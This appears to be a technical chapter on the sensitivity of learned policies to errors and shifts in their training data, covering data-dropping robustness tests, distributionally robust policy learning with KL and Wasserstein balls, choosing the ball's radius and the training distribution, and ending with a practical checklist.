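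Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use these scores to find a small share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Testing every subset would take too long even for small samples. There are more than a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, so at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years. They instead sort the points by influence score, remove the most influential ones and repeat the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, it was fragile, but if it doesn't, removing another subset might still reverse it.

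They applied the test to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans lowered business profit by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had an influence score large enough to change the sign, and removing it changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. The change of sign is not very surprising, because the original estimate was not significant, but it is surprising that removing fewer than one household in a thousand could produce a significant result. Some results in the other studies they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

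A small standard error doesn't protect against this kind of fragility. Suppose a million visitors answer the shop's survey and 51% say yes. The observed share is 20 standard errors above one half, so sampling noise almost certainly did not produce the majority. Yet removing the yes answers of just over 2% of the visitors reverses it. If only ten thousand visitors had answered and 51% had said yes, the share to remove would be about the same. Broderick and colleagues show that the test depends on the size of an effect relative to the variation between data points, which collecting more data does not reduce.

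Removing a share of the distinct data points shifts the empirical distribution by that share in total variation. But the test covers only removals, and additions or alterations can reduce performance more. Suppose the warehouse has inspected 1,000 parcels and found 49 damaged, just within its 5% limit. It would have to lose the records of 21 undamaged parcels for the recorded rate to exceed the limit. If a clerk instead marks two undamaged parcels as damaged, the rate rises to 5.1% and earnings halve.

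### Why a linear approximation misses jumps

A derivative describes the effect of small changes to the current data, so it cannot predict a jump farther away. Suppose 51 of the shop's 101 visitors say yes, and the shop deploys the new page, which scores 1. Changing any visitor's weight slightly leaves the majority intact, so every influence score for the page's score is zero. The approximation therefore predicts that removing any number of visitors has no effect. But removing two who said yes turns the majority against the new page and lowers the score to 0.

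Broderick and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the result is a smooth function of the weights. The shop can satisfy this assumption by computing influence scores for the share of yes answers instead, and checking how few removals bring that share below one half. This works if the analyst knows the threshold. In the experiments with invented biographies, nobody knew it in advance. A local estimate at a mixing ratio of 0.15 would have predicted almost no benefit from adding biographies, although recall rose steeply at higher ratios.

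The approximation can be inaccurate even for smooth problems. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the removal test to gene activity data, notes that the approximation works best for small subsets and can break down for large ones. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out that an approximation can also behave quite differently on the worst subset than on one chosen in advance. Good accuracy on randomly removed points is therefore weak evidence that the approximation will find the points whose removal would change the result most.

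### Retraining on shifted data

Retraining captures jumps in performance because it does not assume that performance changes smoothly with the data. The analyst chooses a plausible shift, applies it to the data, trains a new policy and scores it in the original evaluation. To simulate a shift towards one group of customers, the analyst can give their records more weight or sample them more often. To simulate a faulty sensor, the analyst has to alter the recorded values, because reweighting cannot produce values that are missing from the data.

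Testing several sizes of shift is more informative than testing one. If performance falls by 1 point at ε = 0.01 and by 2 points at ε = 0.02, a Lipschitz bound with a constant of about 100 points per unit of ε is plausible over that range. If performance instead stays level and then falls by 20 points, the analyst can test sizes in between to locate the threshold.

Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of computation because runs must be repeated to average out random variation. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. To measure the difference between two distributions with a standard error of 1 point, the analyst needs 18 runs on each. Testing ten shifts against the original data then takes 198 runs. That is easy for a pricing rule but takes far too much computation for a large language model. Analysts usually substitute smaller models, though a threshold can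 change with model size, as it did in the biography experiments.

### Policies that prepare for the worst case

Some remedies from earlier sections change the learner without naming a set of possible shifts, such as regularisation and bagging. Distributionally robust policy learning, which applies distributionally robust optimisation to policies, does name one: a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution. It chooses the policy π that achieves

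max over π of [ min over Q in the ball of the average score of π under Q ].

If the true distribution lies in the ball, the policy's true score is at least this worst-case value. This guarantee holds whether the records were wrong or the world changed after training.

Suppose a learner must choose between a safe option that always scores 0.60 and a risky one that scores 1 with probability 0.70 and 0 otherwise. The ball contains every distribution Q for which KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ.

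| Radius ρ | Worst-case score of the risky option | Robust choice | Average score if nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Risky | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | Risky | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | Safe | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | Safe | 0.60 |

The stability index is the radius at which the worst score equals a chosen value, whereas a robust learner starts with a fixed radius and finds the worst score. For the risky option, a score of 0.55 corresponds to a radius of 0.05.

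The robust choice can also make F_n less stable. With ρ = 0.023, the learner takes the risky option only if the recorded success rate is above about 0.70. If the true rate is 0.71 but the records show 0.69, the learner switches to the safe option and loses 0.11. An ordinary learner would keep the risky option, because it switches only at 0.60, where both options have the same average score. The robust learner switches where the options' worst cases within the ball are equal but their averages differ, so a small error in the records can have a large effect on average performance, as with the warehouse's damage limit.

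Many real policies must be learned from records of past treatments, which show each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. Robust methods for such data usually combine a prediction of the outcome with a correction based on how likely each treatment was. This combination is called doubly robust because it remains accurate in large samples if either the outcome model or the treatment model is accurate, so the name refers to robustness to modelling errors, not to distribution shift.

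### Matching the ball to the shift

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren et al., 2025) studies concept drift, in which the population stays the same but its responses change. For example, an advertiser might face the same mix of customers as last year, but with different tastes. Wang and colleagues put a separate KL ball around the distribution of outcomes for each kind of person, find the worst average outcome in each ball, and average these worst cases over the unchanged population.

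The method can't search every ball directly, so it uses convex duality to reduce each search to a minimisation over two numbers. It estimates these numbers for each action as functions of a person's characteristics. It splits the data so that it doesn't estimate and evaluate on the same records, corrects the remaining bias, and then selects a policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case score is within order 1/√n of the best achievable, and that no method can improve on this rate in general.

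They compared it with an older method that also allows for changes in the population. The table gives the estimated worst-case reward under concept drift in a simulation with three actions and 19,500 training records.

| Radius | Method for concept drift | Method for joint shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

These gains are large, but they are measured by the same criterion that the new method optimises. Wang and colleagues generated 100 test sets with random concept drift of radius 0.10 and recorded each policy's lowest average reward. The new method scored 0.217, only 7% higher than the older method's 0.202. It also achieved higher worst-case values on data from a French trial of job counselling. Both methods are designed to be robust, so these comparisons don't measure how much performance either loses relative to ordinary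 training when the distribution doesn't shift.

The joint ball is too cautious when the mix of customers can't change, because the learner would give up reward to guard against a shift that can't happen. Suppose half of customers always yield a reward of 1 and the other half always yield 0. With a fixed mix, the average reward is certain to be 0.50. But a joint KL ball of radius 0.10 also contains a population in which only 28% of customers yield a reward of 1, so its worst case is 0.28.

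When the population changes, the analyst can often observe the new mix of people and reweight the data to match it, as Wang and colleagues recommend. If the new mix is not yet known, a worst-case approach makes more sense. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) lets the mix vary within a set distance of the training mix, while the effect of treatment on each kind of person stays fixed. In experiments modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with different counties for training and testing, the robust policies outperformed ordinary ones, and they also performed competitively when there was no shift. Mandal also proves that learning can be faster than 1/√n when few people have a treatment effect close to zero, because a small estimation error then changes few decisions.

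A KL ball can also have the wrong shape because it allows only changes in the probabilities of values that P can already produce. If every past buyer valued a good at exactly 1, the KL ball contains only that distribution, whatever its radius, so a seller who uses it has no reason to charge less. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with slightly lower values, which leads to the discounted price.

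Guarding against every shift within a Wasserstein ball can also favour randomising. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) considers two treatments whose outcomes may shift by up to a fixed Wasserstein distance. It shows that the worst-case shift lowers the score of a policy that commits to one treatment by the full distance, but lowers the score of a policy that picks either with equal probability by only half that distance. Randomising is therefore better in the worst case when the treatments' expected outcomes differ by less than the full distance.

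### Choosing the radius

A radius that is too small barely changes the policy, and one that is too large makes it overly conservative. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) calls this conservatism the main drawback of the approach and tries to shrink the set of shifts with causal knowledge. In the extreme case, every available policy has the same worthless worst case, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) rules this out for a seller by assuming that worst-case revenue is always positive.

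A moderate radius can provide most of the benefit of robust training. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trained cooperating agents with different radii and tested them under a large change in the environment. The average return was 0.037 without robust training, 0.214 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 at 0.2. Larger radii added little, and robust training somewhat reduced performance in the unshifted environment. These figures come from a single game and three random seeds, so they aren't a basis for choosing a radius for other problems.

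Past forecasting errors can help set the radius, but a small estimate may be wrong. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) fitted balls meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time. When the test conditions differed from the training conditions, balls tailored to the context contained it in about 70% of cases, by a numerical approximation, compared with 89% for balls that ignored the context. In another experiment, an adaptive method widened the ball after an abrupt change and recovered within 123 observations, whereas a simpler weighting method took 292. Any such method reacts only after the shift begins to appear in the data.

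### Choosing the training distribution

Designers can sometimes choose the training data. For example, an engineer training a model to imitate a slow physical simulation can decide which inputs to simulate. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, choose the training distribution by optimising the model's average accuracy over a known family of test distributions.

Their starting point applies the Wasserstein bound for a fixed decision to the error of a model that trains on P and faces a test distribution Q:

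error under Q ≤ error under P + (L₁ + L₂) · W(P, Q),

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true function and the model. A training distribution near the test distributions makes the last term small. But a model may fit some regions more easily than others, so the closest distribution isn't always the best.

Guerra and colleagues propose two methods. The first trains a model, calculates how a small shift in the training distribution would change its test error, shifts the distribution in the direction that most reduces that error, and repeats. The second alternates between fitting the model and choosing the distribution that minimises an upper bound on the test error. The second method also works with neural networks, and its bound never increases from one round to the next.

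In one experiment, a model learned a function of five variables from 16,384 examples and was tested on a family of ten normal distributions. Optimising the training distribution lowered the relative error from 0.754 to 0.144. However, the search for this distribution required many evaluations of the true function, and Guerra and colleagues report smaller gains after counting these evaluations. Their experiments also cover only simple families of training distributions.

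Optimising the training distribution can reduce sensitivity as well as error. If F_n is smooth and reaches its maximum inside the permitted range, its slope there is zero, so a small drift from the chosen distribution has only a second-order effect. This argument fails if F_n jumps near the maximum. In the maze experiment that mixed recordings with experience, the score collapsed at the next mixing ratio above the best one. A designer who picks the best ratio should therefore also test the ratios on either side of it.

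### A practical order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and to retrain on shifted data only where a jump is plausible.

1. Fix the evaluation and the largest acceptable loss. Then list the likely faults in the data, since small errors in every record and large errors in a few call for different distances.
2. Retrain several times on the original data, with new random seeds and resampled records. A shift whose effect is smaller than this variation is hard to detect and may not matter much.
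3. Look for thresholds in the learner and the task, such as hard limits, and calculate how far the data are from each. For the warehouse, this takes one division and reveals that two wrong records are enough.
4. Compute influence scores for the smooth quantity behind each decision, remove the most influential points and refit once.
5. Retrain on shifted data at several sizes of shift. Include added and altered records as well as missing ones, and start with the shifts that came closest to a threshold.
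6. Choose a remedy that fits the fault. Regularisation or bagging helps when a few points dominate, a discounted price when small errors lose sales, and a margin or soft constraint near a limit. Worst-case training is worth trying if the analyst can name the kind of shift and its rough size.
7. Repeat the retraining with the remedy in place, and compare performance without a shift too. A remedy can move a threshold closer to the data, as the robust choice between the safe and risky options did.
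8. Before deployment, test the finished policy under changed conditions, for example with the stability index. A policy that survives errors in its training data may still fail when its environment changes.
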